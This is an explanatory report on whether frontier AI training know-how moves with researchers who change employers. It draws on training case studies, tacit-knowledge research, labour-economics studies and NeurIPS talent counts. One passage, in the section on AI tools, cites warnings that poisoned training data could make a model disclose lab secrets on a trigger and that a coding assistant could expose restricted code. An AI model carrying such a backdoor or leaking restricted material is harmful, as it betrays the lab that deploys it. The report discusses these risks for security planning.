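# Do researchers carry frontier AI know-how with them? Judging and managing the transfer of training skill through people

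## What people who train frontier models know, and why it may travel with them

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. Companies produce one in a training run, which often lasts months. During the run, a large computing cluster passes data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Only a few companies can train models at this level. Some of what their staff know is recorded in papers, code and internal documents, and some is skill they picked up by doing the work.

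According to a common claim, this know-how reaches new firms and countries mainly through people who have already trained such models. An engineer who leaves for a competitor, or who moves home from California to Beijing, takes it along. The claim is true only if documents leave out something useful, and if moving a person supplies the missing part better than the alternatives do. The alternatives are these:

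- Papers and technical reports describe a model's design and often its data and test results. Anyone can read them, and for most of the field's history they were the normal way to learn a new method.
- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a newcomer a finished product to build on. Their designs spread too: Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from a company that hosts and trains open models, notes that the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the architecture of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.
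- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech models, and the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that one common use today is to create synthetic training data.
- Theft can take code, documents or parameters without anyone changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, warn that technical insights can also leak through conversations and visible screens.
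- Independent rediscovery needs no contact with the original developer. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

### Where judgment enters a training run

Frontier companies disclose little about how their training runs go, so the useful evidence comes from groups that train smaller models in the open. The fullest account is Hugging Face's playbook, which follows SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, through nearly a month of training on 384 graphics processors and 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

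The work begins with choosing data. Reports usually list the datasets, the filters and the proportions, but readers can't tell from them whether a proportion that worked for one model will work for the next. Hugging Face started with a published recommendation that a quarter of the mixture be computer code, saw scores on English-language tests drop significantly, and cut code to 10%. Training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text. The finished recipe can also make the work look more deliberate than it was. Marin, an open model-building project, made several unplanned changes to the data for its 8-billion-parameter model as deadlines moved and new datasets came out.

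Teams choose between options with small test runs called ablations. They train a small model, or train for a short time, with one thing changed and compare the results. Papers report these comparisons, but no team can test everything, so someone has to guess which changes to test and whether a gain seen over 100 billion tokens will hold at 11 trillion.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, Hugging Face hit four problems that its test runs had not revealed. In one, the loss (the measure of prediction error that teams watch during a run) became noisy after the team replaced the software that feeds in data. The team remembered a similar pattern from a shuffling bug it had investigated years earlier, and reshuffled the data in about an hour.

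Another problem was more expensive. After 1 trillion tokens the loss was still falling normally, but the model scored below the team's older, smaller model at the same point in training. The team had saved versions of the older model for comparison and had already tested nearly everything else, so it suspected the code that splits a model across processors. That code was giving every part the same random seed. The team fixed it and started the run again. Anyone can now copy the fix, which takes a line or two of code, but it was harder to know that the scores were too low and where to look for the cause.

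The best-documented judgment call is how to respond to loss spikes, which are sudden rises in training error. Some pass within a few steps, while others are the start of a collapse. Waiting may waste computing time, but returning to a checkpoint (an earlier saved copy of the model) discards finished work. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, reports that the team training PaLM, a Google model, saw roughly 20 spikes and recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each one and skipping the data that set it off. The developers of OPT, a Meta model, instead lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and restarted.

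Part of this has since become a rule. The *K2-V2* team (2025) let narrow loss spikes pass and rolled back only for wide ones. Developers can also check for damage afterwards. The team behind *BioMatrix* (2026), a biological model, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. But nobody can measure the width of a spike while it is rising. The *K2-Horizon* team (2026), whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, found that the gradient norm, a standard measure of how strongly the data is pushing the parameters, gives little warning. And according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the usual remedies can improve stability without showing what caused the spikes.

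Experienced people also misjudge loss spikes. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model spiked early in training, but it recovered quickly each time and was far ahead of the project's other test models, so the team thought the run was okay. Around step 70,000 the spikes became persistent. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) lists the remedies that failed, including tighter limits on updates and a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). At step 80,000 the team switched to an architecture with an extra normalization step, and the loss then stabilized, according to Marin's retrospective. The blog post adds that one researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects. So at this scale one person's judgment could be enough to keep a run going, and the next team can start with the better architecture because the project published its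 log.

Post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills and behavior, depends more on taste. Reports list the datasets, settings and scores, but these don't always show how a model will behave. Hugging Face once chose an instruction dataset that looked strong on paper and got a model that answered greetings with equations. In SmolLM3, a bug removed the persona instructions from the training examples. Fixing it didn't change the test scores, and the team noticed the problem only because it had chatted with the model.

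Someone also has to keep the cluster working. SmolLM3's training speed fell sharply within hours of launch, partly because the shared storage system was evicting pieces of the 24-terabyte dataset mid-run. The team moved the data onto each machine, but a replacement for a failed machine then needed 1.5 hours to load it, so they kept a spare with the data already in place. Papers seldom cover this kind of knowledge. Much of it applies to only one cluster, which limits its value to a new employer. That value also depends on how much of it one person knows without the team.

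All these examples are now public, which weakens the claim. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could today pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. The skill was scarce then but is now largely codified, meaning that a stranger can use it from papers, code or documents. If people are the main carriers of any know-how, it is probably know-how about recent, unpublished methods. Hugging Face still values experience highly. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains one every year.

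### Lasers and bombs

The idea that skilled people know things they cannot fully write down comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. It is usually called tacit knowledge, and the usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody could teach by letter. Some of a laboratory's unpublished methods are tacit in this sense. Others would fit in an email and are unpublished only because the laboratory keeps them secret. The difference matters for policy because a thief can copy a secret method but not a feel for when a training run is going wrong.

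The best-known test of this idea is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't. Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build it had visited or telephoned one that already knew how, or had gained staff from one.

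The builders often did not know which details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example that the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. Someone working from the circuit diagram would put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working. A visitor to a laboratory with a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode. Laboratories with working lasers could also be wrong about what mattered. One gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, and a laboratory that attempted it failed, while an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail with complete success.

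The study is weaker evidence for a claim about job moves than its reputation suggests, though. Only four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved a person moving long-term, and the others were shorter contacts such as visits and calls. Some of the gaps in the literature were also deliberate. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". Rival AI companies don't give each other tours of their clusters, so hiring may now pass on the kind of know-how that laboratory visits did in 1971. Conversations between friends at different companies may also pass on some of it.

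Nuclear weapons design is closer to frontier AI in scale, with thousands of staff and some of the largest computers of its day. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that it too depends on tacit knowledge. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgment about when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put this knowledge in a classified textbook and failed, saying "It's too dynamic." Designers had a motive to emphasize tacit knowledge, since a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work, but the minority of laboratory staff who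 favored a ban did not deny the role of such knowledge either.

The spread of the atomic bomb is weaker evidence for the claim. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but no veterans of the American project. They took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain took five years, even though it could draw on some of the more than twenty people it had sent to the American laboratory at Los Alamos. France and China succeeded without designers from an earlier program, and China took roughly nine years.

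MacKenzie and Spinardi set out to show that documents alone did not make copying easy, and they were clearly right. But a lack of veterans stopped nobody on this list, and Britain was not quick even though it had them. The comparison is rough, because Britain had fewer resources and its veterans had each seen only part of the work. Still, it suggests a more modest claim about AI, that experienced people save a newcomer time and failed attempts, but a rich and determined newcomer can eventually manage without them.

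### Fewer papers, more private knowledge

When laboratories publish their methods, a competitor can read most of what it needs and hire people for the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Once laboratories stop publishing, their former staff also become a source of information that would previously have appeared in papers. This makes hiring them more valuable, even if their skills are no harder to write down than before.

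The most detailed evidence on this shift comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). They linked a database of academic publications to confidential US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. People who leave universities tend to stop publishing, so a study based on papers alone loses track of them.

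Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The academics who left for industry were disproportionately young. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left for industry each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, all of the growth in these departures came from moves to large firms more than 20 years old. Researchers born in China made up 19% of those in US industry in the second decade of the data, up from 15% in the first.

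Pay moved the same way. In industry, the earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while in academia they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew fivefold to about $1.5 million. The real gap is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, from three years before the move to three years after. Relative to that group, the leavers wrote about 65% fewer papers per year and produced 530% more patents. The increase in patents is large only in relative terms, because few academics patent at all, and the chance of patenting in a given year rose by 6 percentage points. Patents are also public, so some of the knowledge still gets out.

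This is good evidence that knowledge moved into companies and out of public view, but only indirect evidence about frontier know-how. The data end in 2021, before the current race between AI companies, and cover anyone who publishes mainly in AI, most of whom have never trained a leading model. The study looks at moves from universities to firms and measures papers, patents and pay. It does not measure whether the new employers became more capable.

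Whether researchers carry training know-how with them affects hiring, security and visa policy. A company trying to catch up has to choose between paying millions for people who have run large training runs and spending the same money on computing power and its own failed attempts. A leading company has to divide its security effort between its staff (vetting, contracts, limits on who sees what) and its code and model parameters. A government that denies a foreign researcher a visa loses that person's work, and it protects know-how only if the researcher would have taken away something that papers, open-weight models or theft would not have provided anyway.

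## Separating what one researcher can carry from what only a team holds

Portable knowledge is know-how that one person can take to a new employer and use there. Team-embedded knowledge works only with particular colleagues, tools, code and routines. Claims about "what researchers know" usually mix the two, which makes it hard to judge what a single hire is worth to a competitor. Listing the know-how behind a model and identifying who or what holds each item helps separate them.

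### How to sort the items

A useful first step is to list the kinds of know-how involved. The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. It sorts them into groups that work well as a checklist: pretraining, post-training, and methods that make a finished model cheaper or more capable in use. The report's definition excludes raw data and model parameters, so a fuller list would add the data, the company's internal tests, and the routines that keep its cluster running.

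Broad items of know-how need to be split into parts, because one person may know some parts and not others. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good grade. A company's "recipe" for this consists of an algorithm, its settings, a collection of tasks and the programs that grade the answers.

Then ask six questions about each item. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues developed them for companies that are deciding what to protect, but they suit job moves too:

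- Size: how much information does it contain? A tuning trick fits in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: who needs it to do their job? Every extra person is another possible leaver.
- Medium: does it live in documents, code, machines or people's heads?
- Observability: can outsiders work it out from the model's answers, speed or test scores? If so, a competitor doesn't need to hire anyone to get it.
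- Transferability: does it work with other models, hardware and tasks?
- Shelf life: how long until something better replaces it, or someone else discovers it? This can be anything from weeks to years.

The size of a codebase matters more when a researcher changes jobs than when someone steals the code. A thief can copy the whole repository, but a researcher who respects their contract leaves with only what they remember.

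The last step is to assign each item to a document, a person, a team or the infrastructure (code, machines, data and stored results). Many items have several holders. A training recipe, for example, can exist in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' memories. The right choice is the smallest holder that would be enough to make the item work at another well-equipped company. An assessor can find it by asking what the leaver still couldn't do at a new company with plenty of computing power but no files.

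The people who chose a data mixture will remember its proportions, which fit on a page, and can carry the reasons for them too. Outsiders can guess the proportions only roughly. The proportions don't transfer well, though, as Hugging Face found with computer code. The filtered data is far too large for anyone to remember, so only the infrastructure holds it.

The table below applies the same questions to a hypothetical frontier model, for a researcher who leaves to join a company with a large cluster and competent engineers. It does not account for restrictions from contracts or trade-secret law. The times are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have published measurements.

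| Item | Size and medium | Access and observability | Transferability and shelf life | Main holder | What one leaver could rebuild, and how fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling rule (a formula that predicts how error falls with more data and computing power) | A formula and a few constants, in documents and memory | Most researchers use it; outsiders see little | The formula works elsewhere for years; the constants change with the data and design | Person | The formula in a day, new constants after weeks of test runs |
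| Fix for unstable training | A few lines of code | The pretraining team knows it; outsiders see nothing | Often works elsewhere; lasts until others find it, perhaps months | Person | All of it, within days |
| Data mixture | A page of proportions and many terabytes of data | The data team knows it; outsiders can guess roughly | Proportions transfer poorly, filtering methods better; about a year | Person for the proportions, infrastructure for the data | The proportions in a day; the data would take a team months |
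| Reinforcement-learning recipe | A short algorithm, plus thousands of tasks and their grading programs | Several teams hold parts; outsiders see the general approach | The algorithm transfers well, the tasks less so; months | Team | A basic version in weeks; good tasks would take a team months |
| Training software | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Many engineers use it; outsiders see nothing | Depends on the chips and network; lasts years with upkeep | Infrastructure | The main design choices at once; a working system in months, with help |
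| Cluster fault handling | Scripts, logs and the habits of the staff on call | Operations staff know it; outsiders see nothing | Mostly useful on one cluster; lasts until the hardware changes | Team | General habits at once; the details take months on the new cluster |
| Internal evaluation suite | Tests, grading programs and years of past scores | Most staff use it; outsiders see nothing | Ideas for tests transfer; tests lose value once models master them | Infrastructure | A simple version in weeks, but never the past scores |
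| Habit of choosing good experiments | Judgment that nobody can fully write down | A few senior people have it; outsiders see only results | Transfers well and lasts years | Person | Nothing to rebuild, but it needs computing power and colleagues who trust it |

No row lists a document as the main holder, because anything a stranger could use from published text is already outside the company, and internal documents stay behind when employees leave.

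By these estimates, a departing researcher brings three of the eight items almost completely: the scaling rule, the stability fix and the habit of choosing good experiments. They can start on the other five, but several of those would take a new team months. The table also leaves out knowledge of what failed. Someone who knows that five promising methods didn't work can save a new employer from trying them, and this leaves no trace in the new company's code.

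### Secrets of a few lines, and the organizations that find them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Attention changed the whole field, yet people at their workshop said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company therefore can't protect itself by guarding only a few large assets such as its model parameters.

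This finding is a judgment. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly about kinds of attack and the defenses against them, but nobody scored a set of insights for value and ease of protection to see whether the two were correlated. The example may also mislead, because ideas become famous partly by being simple enough to spread. A list of famous insights will therefore contain few large, messy systems, even if those systems are valuable to their owners.

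Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress how easily secrets could leak. But the claim is plausible. The stability fix in the table is this kind of secret, and so was the random-seed bug that made Hugging Face restart its training run.

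The opposing view is that a large training system depends on a whole organization, so a secret is worth little without one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe helps only someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Someone without these resources could still sell the recipe to a better-equipped buyer or use it to close one gap.

Amodei's other remarks that evening also support this view. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on its model but billions on the research and other work around it. He was worried because a Chinese company could now match the engineering innovations of the leading American companies. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run, excluding earlier research and test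 runs. Outside analysts cited by RAND put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

The two views are largely compatible. A few lines of code can cost $100 million to find because the search involves many failed experiments on expensive machines. A researcher who leaves can take the result with them, but the ability to find the next one stays mostly with the team and its computing cluster.

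RAND cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret that halves it again would therefore put its new owner about eight months ahead of average progress. Amodei's estimate at the event, that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls fourfold each year, implies a lead of about six months. These are averages, and the lead can last longer if nobody else is close to finding the same insight. For instance, someone who obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have used it to improve every later model they trained.

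Methods are also only part of progress. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. RAND estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year and computing power for frontier training about fivefold, so effective compute grows roughly fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth by multiplication, methods account for about two fifths of that growth (log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41). Even a company that hired people with every secret would need a great many chips to keep up.

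### Analysts, surgeons and inventors

No study seems to have tracked how well people who train frontier models perform after changing employers. Researchers have studied this in other trades and generally find that people perform worse without their old colleagues and equipment.

The best-known evidence comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of professional investors ranked them among the best in an industry. Analysts suit this kind of study because most worked around New York and kept the same industry and customers when they moved, so the main thing that changed was the employer. In interviews, 85% of the Wall Street respondents said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the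 bank.

In the year after changing banks, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The drop was largest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed. Those who moved from a small bank to a big one often had no drop, but they didn't improve.

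In a later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that analysts who moved alone had some of the steepest declines in performance, while those who moved with teammates had no significant decline, either at first or later. This is the strongest reason to think that moving a group differs from moving its members one by one. But moving together doesn't guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, 70 of its staff moved together to another firm, and most of the stars among them left within two years.

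These studies have weaknesses. The rankings measured clients' opinions, including how helpful and reachable they found an analyst, and a smaller bank may have offered worse service. People also choose when to move and whom to take along, so the analysts who persuaded colleagues to follow them may have been better analysts, or better managers, to begin with.

Surgeons give a cleaner comparison because some work at several hospitals during the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied cardiac surgeons who did so in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, while recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference, so the same surgeon could perform better at one hospital than at another.

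Familiar colleagues are one likely reason. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) studied two heart procedures using records from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. It measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had worked before with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%.

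Inventing is closer to AI research than surgery is. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) measures what an inventor loses when a collaboration ends. People often stop working together because the work is going badly, so the researchers studied collaborations ended by the deaths of 4,714 inventors aged 60 or younger. They compared about 14,000 surviving co-inventors with a similar number whose co-inventors had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower.

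Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in close-knit teams and was not explained by coworkers at the same firm who had never invented anything with the person who died. The value of a partnership grew as the partners worked together, so it came from shared experience rather than a lucky match at the start. This is mildly good news for a company that hires a single researcher, because the newcomer can build new partnerships, but doing so takes several projects.

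A German study of 845 unexpected inventor deaths, *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), makes the result less clear. The remaining collaborators became moderately less productive overall, but those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor did not. Those colleagues were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues favor the explanation that the employer needed to fill the gap and gave the remaining staff more resources. A well-funded AI lab could do the same after a departure.

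Both studies measure the loss to people who stay behind. Someone who changes jobs alone loses all their daily collaborators at once, which may be worse. The closest evidence comes from bankruptcies, which force inventors to find new jobs. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their firm went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive.

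The comparison with model training holds best for the items in the table that belong to a team or the infrastructure. Someone used to an excellent internal evaluation suite and a reliable cluster will probably get less done without them, much like an analyst who left a big bank. The size of the drop should depend on the destination. Leading labs use broadly similar chips and methods, so moving between two of them is like moving between similar banks, while moving to a startup or a less well-equipped foreign lab is like moving to a small bank. The drop probably depends on the role too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* draws the same lesson from American football, where a star's ability to repeat a performance elsewhere sometimes depends on the job.

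The comparison fails in a more important way. All these studies measure how well individuals perform, whereas a competitor may mainly want to learn what they know. An analyst who has a bad year is a bad hire. But an AI researcher could struggle at a new lab for a year and still repay the cost of hiring them if, in the first week, they explained one method that the whole lab then used. Surgeons and analysts seldom bring secrets of this kind. The studies therefore say a good deal about lasting skill and very little about small secrets, which need no period of adjustment. (Patent studies of hiring come closer to measuring the knowledge that a new employer gains.)

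Time also matters more in AI. Analysts who moved between similar banks needed two years to recover. At RAND's threefold yearly rate, training methods would become about nine times as efficient in that time, and much of what a newcomer knew on arrival would be out of date. A lab therefore needs to use a new hire's secrets quickly, though it can wait to benefit from their judgment.

### When AI tools hold the know-how

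AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing essentially all code within about a year, but said programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it should work with other code and whether the design was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

This probably moves some know-how out of people's heads. An engineer who has a coding agent write the software that feeds data into a training run may never learn the details that engineers once worked out by hand, and so has less to take to a new job. The agent's logs record the instructions, the failed attempts and the fix that worked. With a tool that can search these logs and the lab's code, a newcomer can find answers to many questions they would once have asked a veteran, so the lab loses less when the veteran leaves.

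But the same tools make it easier to use what a departing researcher does remember. The table lists training software under infrastructure because nobody can memorize tens of thousands of lines of code. With good coding agents, a researcher only needs to remember what the software should do, which designs failed and how to tell whether the new version works, and the agents can write the code. That might take weeks instead of the months listed in the table. The size of a codebase would then protect a company's know-how less than it used to, and a researcher's good judgment would be worth more to a new employer.

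Know-how in tools can also leak without anyone changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code might reveal restricted work to employees not permitted to see it. An attacker could also poison training data so that a model reveals secrets when given a particular trigger. They also note that a model's parameters can reveal some of the methods behind it. If a lab trains a model on its own code and research logs, anyone who steals that model might also get much of the lab's know-how.

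The evidence for all this is thin. RAND reports that security practitioners at frontier companies are increasingly concerned about leaks through AI tools, but it doesn't measure how much know-how the tools hold or how often they leak it. Its main workshop took place in May 2025, before AI wrote most of the labs' code. No public study shows whether labs now slow down less when senior people leave. The labs could find out from records they already keep, for example by checking whether new hires run their first useful experiment sooner than new hires did in 2024, and whether hires from rival labs still have a head start over other hires.

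## Counting who moves: talent datasets and how to read them

Outsiders can't see a lab's records, so they count researchers using public sources. Most of the numbers in the debate over AI talent come from the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). These lists are good evidence of where published researchers studied and work, but much weaker evidence of who can train a frontier model.

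### From author list to dataset

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, established the usual method with its Global AI Talent Tracker. Its staff chose a conference, drew a random sample of the accepted papers and looked up every author. They counted the country of an author's first degree as the author's origin and the current affiliation as the workplace, and the results depend on these definitions as well as on the conference and sample chosen.

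NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* prefers acceptances to citation counts because survey papers collect citations easily and groups of researchers can inflate each other's numbers. But the conference has grown from 1,428 papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, so the group counted as "top" researchers is now much larger. Results also depend on how selective the cutoff is. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) estimated that about 25% of all authors at the 2018 conference were Chinese-born, compared with 9% of those whose papers were among the few chosen for oral presentation.

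Early samples were small because looking people up by hand is slow. For 2022, MacroPolo traced 867 authors across 186 papers and gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That margin fits a sample of 186 papers better than one of 867 people, which is sensible because coauthors often share an employer. Figures for subgroups are much less reliable. MacroPolo estimated that 78% of Chinese-born authors who went to graduate school in the US stayed with US institutions afterward, based on 11 of 14 people.

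Papers don't list nationality, so these datasets use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree at MIT therefore counts as American, and a foreign student who took one in Beijing counts as Chinese. MacroPolo thought the rule might slightly understate the Chinese share. The rule also ignores citizenship, so a US citizen who graduated in China in 1995 is still "Chinese-origin" in these datasets. "China-educated" is a more accurate label for this group.

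"Workplace" can mean the country where someone works or the country where their employer has its headquarters. Kaiming He's career shows the difference. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), He studied in Beijing and Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote a paper on residual networks that became the century's most cited research. MacroPolo's dataset for the 2018 conference used the headquarters country, so it would have counted a researcher at that laboratory as working for an American institution. MacroPolo's 2022 tracker recorded both countries.

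A country's share also depends on where a dataset draws borders. MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China, and other counts list it separately. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), a report on another AI conference, gives Hong Kong 7.7% of the papers, enough to lift China's share above half if the two are combined.

Finally, an affiliation shows only where a researcher is at one time, so it doesn't distinguish someone who never left China from a returnee, who studied or worked abroad and then moved back. Counting affiliations also gives a doctoral student the same weight as the head of a laboratory. National totals miss moves within a country, such as Yao Shunyu's move from Anthropic to Google, which The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes.

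### The 2025 conference, counted twice

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived the tracker at Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. Of the researchers they traced, 41% worked in China in 2025, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the US, down from 46%. The share of all researchers who were educated in China rose from 46% to 57%. Of that group, 69% worked in China, up from 57%.

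The new sample is far larger than MacroPolo's. Researchers enter their own career histories on OpenReview, the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Carnegie processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. It could trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors from first degree to current employer.

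Sampling error is tiny with so many people, but the sample isn't random. It leaves out everyone with an incomplete history, who may differ from the rest. China leads the US in the sample by 660 people, 4,174 to 3,514, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report on the study. If the US led by just over 4 percentage points among the 15,397 authors left out, the two countries would be level overall.

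A separate count makes that less likely. For *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found about 37% working in Chinese organizations and 32% in American ones. A sample of 600 papers can't establish a five-point lead by itself, but this one also puts China ahead, as Carnegie's figures do, and it doesn't rely on authors having complete profiles. China probably did lead in 2025, perhaps by a little less than Carnegie's figures suggest.

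The main counts compare as follows. Carnegie has two rows because it published its own figures for 2022.

| Count and conference year | Authors traced | China-educated | Work in China | Work in US | China-educated who work in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% | not published |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | about 3,150 (estimate) | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
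| The Economist, 2025 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

Both 42% and 46% are cited as the American figure for 2022. The gap is within MacroPolo's margin of error, so they don't really conflict. Carnegie also seems to have recounted 2022 with a larger sample, since its figures for that year include 1,460 China-educated authors, more than MacroPolo's whole sample. If those authors made up 46% of Carnegie's sample, it had about 3,150 authors.

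Mixing MacroPolo's and Carnegie's figures can reverse a trend. Carnegie reports a four-point rise in the share of top researchers at US organizations who were educated in China, and its figures imply about 32% in 2022 and 36% in 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites MacroPolo's figure of 38% for 2022. Comparing that with Carnegie's 2025 figure would wrongly suggest that American institutions had become slightly less dependent on China-educated researchers. The Economist's figure for 2025 is roughly 35%, the same as the share with an American first degree. These percentages cover universities as well as companies, so they don't show the makeup of any particular AI lab.

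Carnegie's "brain drain" figures for 2025 show a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the US. They cover everyone in the sample who took a first degree in one country and worked in another, whenever they moved, so they are easy to misread as migration during 2025. China's loss includes, for example, a professor who left Beijing in 1998.

Carnegie also found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the US for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The direction of the imbalance is clear, but the decline is uncertain because the 2022 ratio depends on very few Americans. The Korean report's counts imply that the 2022 sample included about 460 China-educated researchers in the US, so a ratio of 46 means about ten Americans in China. Five more Americans in the sample would have lowered the 2022 ratio to about 31.

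### How China gained while most migrants stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed the same people over time. This shows where each person went, which counting a new group of authors each time can't do. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 China-educated researchers at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 worked for Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

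Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and the other 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those in companies worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. With only 100 people in the sample, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, though even at 18% most would have stayed.

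This is compatible with the table, in which the US share falls from 59% to 34% over the same six years. The follow-up covers people who were already in the US in 2019, while each conference count includes thousands of newcomers, and most of the China-educated newcomers work in China.

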